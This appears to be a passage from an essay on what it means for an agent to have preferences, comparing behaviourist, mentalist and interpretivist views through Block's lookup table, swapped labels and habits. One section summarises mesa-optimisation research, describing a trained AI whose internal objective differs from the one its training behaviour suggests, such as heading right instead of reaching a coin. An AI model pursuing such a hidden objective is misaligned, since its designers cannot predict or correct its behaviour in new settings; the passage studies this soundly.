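| Case | Behaviourism | Mentalism | Interpretivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant table lists a chocolate lover's choice in every situation | Prefers chocolate | Probably has no preference | Prefers chocolate, if the pattern is all that matters |
| A chocolate lover takes vanilla because someone swapped the labels | Depends on how the researcher describes the options | Prefers chocolate | Prefers chocolate |
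| An agent reliably takes chocolate but stores no values | Prefers chocolate | Depends on what else the habit responds to | Prefers chocolate, if this predicts its behaviour in new situations |

The table of choices is a version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to refute behaviourism about intelligence. Programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could converse as sensibly as a person.

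Ned Block compares a machine that looks up its replies in a stored list to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the skill isn't his. If Aunt Bertha loves chocolate, we could likewise say that a machine with a list of her dessert choices only echoes her taste. The entry that makes it take chocolate today has no connection with tomorrow's entry. Someone could delete the first without changing the second, so no single state motivates the machine's choices in general.

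A behaviourist can accept that the machine has a preference, and the table also passes Dennett's test, since "whatever a chocolate lover would choose" is a much shorter description than the list. But such a table is unlikely in practice because of its size. If an agent could face any of ten situations each minute, a table for one hour would need to cover 10⁶⁰ sequences, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. When a real agent chooses sensibly across a huge range of new situations, we can be confident that it isn't using such a table.

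Block rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as the table's, so Martians with mechanisms very different from ours could still be intelligent. If the same holds for preferences, a monkey and a language model could both prefer one thing to another through quite different mechanisms.

The swapped labels are harder for behaviourists. Suppose Maya takes the tub marked "chocolate" and gets vanilla. The researcher could record her choice as vanilla, going by the contents, or as chocolate, going by the label. The label gives the better description only because it matches what Maya believed. Block describes a similar argument by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will take one only if he doesn't think it is a joke tube of axle grease and doesn't mind owing a favour in return. We therefore can't define wanting ice cream in terms of choices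 without mentioning other mental states.

The behaviourist's best reply is to define beliefs and preferences together, as economists do when they infer both from choices between gambles. This works if the agent meets strict consistency conditions, and if its liking for a prize doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it wins. Maya's later choices would also help, since she would probably put the vanilla back after one spoonful. For the same reason, an interpretivist can account for her mistake, and swapped labels are a simple explanation of it. Dennett rejects an interpretation once its defenders need far-fetched stories, such as one in which a person mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

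Agents without stored values may be common. Hayden and Niv argued that a brain could choose well without computing values, and Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that the orbitofrontal cortex doesn't seem to be involved in choices that training has made habitual. A mentalist could test such a habit by letting the agent learn that the chocolate has spoiled. If the agent switches to vanilla without first eating any spoiled chocolate, something in it combines a belief with a motive, whether or not it stores a value. If it keeps taking chocolate, its behavior is probably better called a habit than a preference.

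Requiring a stored value for each good would exclude many ordinary choices, because people often decide while acting, for instance by picking up two bottles of wine and reading the labels. Petracca makes this objection to neuroscientists who define economic choice as a choice between goods rather than between actions.

### The objective that fits and the objective inside

AI researchers make a distinction similar to the one between behaviourism and mentalism. It comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training is a search through possible settings of a network for ones that score well on an objective the designers chose, but the finished network may or may not do any searching itself. Similarly, people design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do so.

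Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it does search, for example by comparing possible plans, and they call the objective it uses to score the plans its *mesa-objective*. Its *behavioural objective* is the one its behaviour appears to serve, which they define as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The two objectives can differ. For example, an agent whose behaviour in training fits "reach the coin" might be scoring its plans by how far to the right they take it.

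The distinction rests on several assumptions:

- The network searches, as MuZero does, and represents the objective of that search explicitly. A network that has only learned good habits has no mesa-objective at all.
- Researchers can tell which part is the objective, which is Armstrong's problem of labels again.
- There is one behavioural objective to compare it with. Inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves many, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a bottle cap has a trivial one, which rewards whatever it does.

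An explicit objective may also leave out some of what we would call an agent's preferences. Suppose a chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate and also tends to bring its queen out early. This tendency could result from how the program prunes its search, without any part of it scoring early queen moves. An interpretivist could still say that the program likes to play this way, and would predict its openings better by doing so. Distinguishing the explicit objective from the one attributed to the agent based on its behaviour is most useful for systems that plan, where a difference between the two could lead to very different behaviour in a new environment.

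### A robot with nothing to find

The writer Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings, and fires at any area where the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone who watched it for a while would say it wants to rid the world of blue things.

Then someone brings in a grey projector that displays a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram every time, to no effect, whereas a robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. If someone covers its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. The goal of minimising blue isn't in its program and was only a rough summary of what the robot did in ordinary surroundings.

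Eliminativists suspect that people are like this too. We can say that someone who eats dinner at six every day prefers to eat then, but on Alexander's view this summarises the habit and doesn't explain it. A person may deny that ghosts exist and still run from a creaking staircase at midnight. We can look for a hidden belief that produces both reactions, or accept that different situations set off different behaviour. If tastes work the same way, a person may have no true preference between chocolate and vanilla, only many tendencies, some for hot days and some for cold ones.

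Eliminativists are right that a short record of behaviour can suggest a goal that isn't there. Their conclusion about people is less convincing, because a preference may be real even if no single neuron or line of code stores it, just as a compressed photograph can contain a red dot that no single bit of the file stores. Also, people who want to get rid of the blue light will switch off the projector once they understand how it works. Teaching the robot about projectors would not change what it shoots, because its program has no way to use that knowledge.

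Many agents probably fall somewhere between the two. The rats that approached the salt lever seem to have used what they knew about it, but they also nibbled it, even though nibbling didn't help them get salt.

### Which evidence could settle a dispute?

Suppose two researchers have watched an agent take chocolate every day for a year. One thinks it likes chocolate and the other thinks it wants to please them. A behaviourist would offer it the two tubs when it believes nobody is watching, and then vary everything else that might matter. For a strict behaviourist, researchers who know the agent's whole policy have nothing left to disagree about, and the maximiser and the minimiser are one agent described in two ways.

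A mentalist thinks these two agents may really differ, and would accept any evidence that bears on the difference, including what the agents say, recordings of their activity and the effects of changing their internal signals. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A *paramorphic* model predicts the right choices by the wrong process, like formulas that predict a billiards player's shots, while a *homeomorphic* model also matches the process. Choices can show that a model is at least paramorphic, but researchers usually need other evidence to show that it is homeomorphic.

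Dietrich and List also describe a compromise in which preferences are real mental states but economists use only choices as evidence for them. This view is coherent, but it implies that some questions about preferences have answers that economists can't find.

An interpretivist would judge each account by how much of the agent's behaviour it predicts for the effort it takes to use. Internal evidence counts if it improves the predictions, and a slightly more accurate account isn't automatically better if it is harder to use. If "likes chocolate" and "wants to please" did equally well in every respect, an interpretivist could conclude that neither is the correct description.

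These views can disagree about what is good for someone who eats ice cream every night and regrets it every morning. Gul and Pesendorfer would judge this by the person's choices, and they call welfare analysis based on neuroscience "a form of social activism". A mentalist can say that the person prefers fruit but gives in to temptation, and can look for evidence of a conflict in the brain or in what the person says. Noah Smith objects that every measure of welfare, including one based on choices, involves a moral judgement. If he is right, a complete account of this person's choices and brain could explain why they eat the ice cream, but we would still need a moral judgement to decide whether to buy them more.
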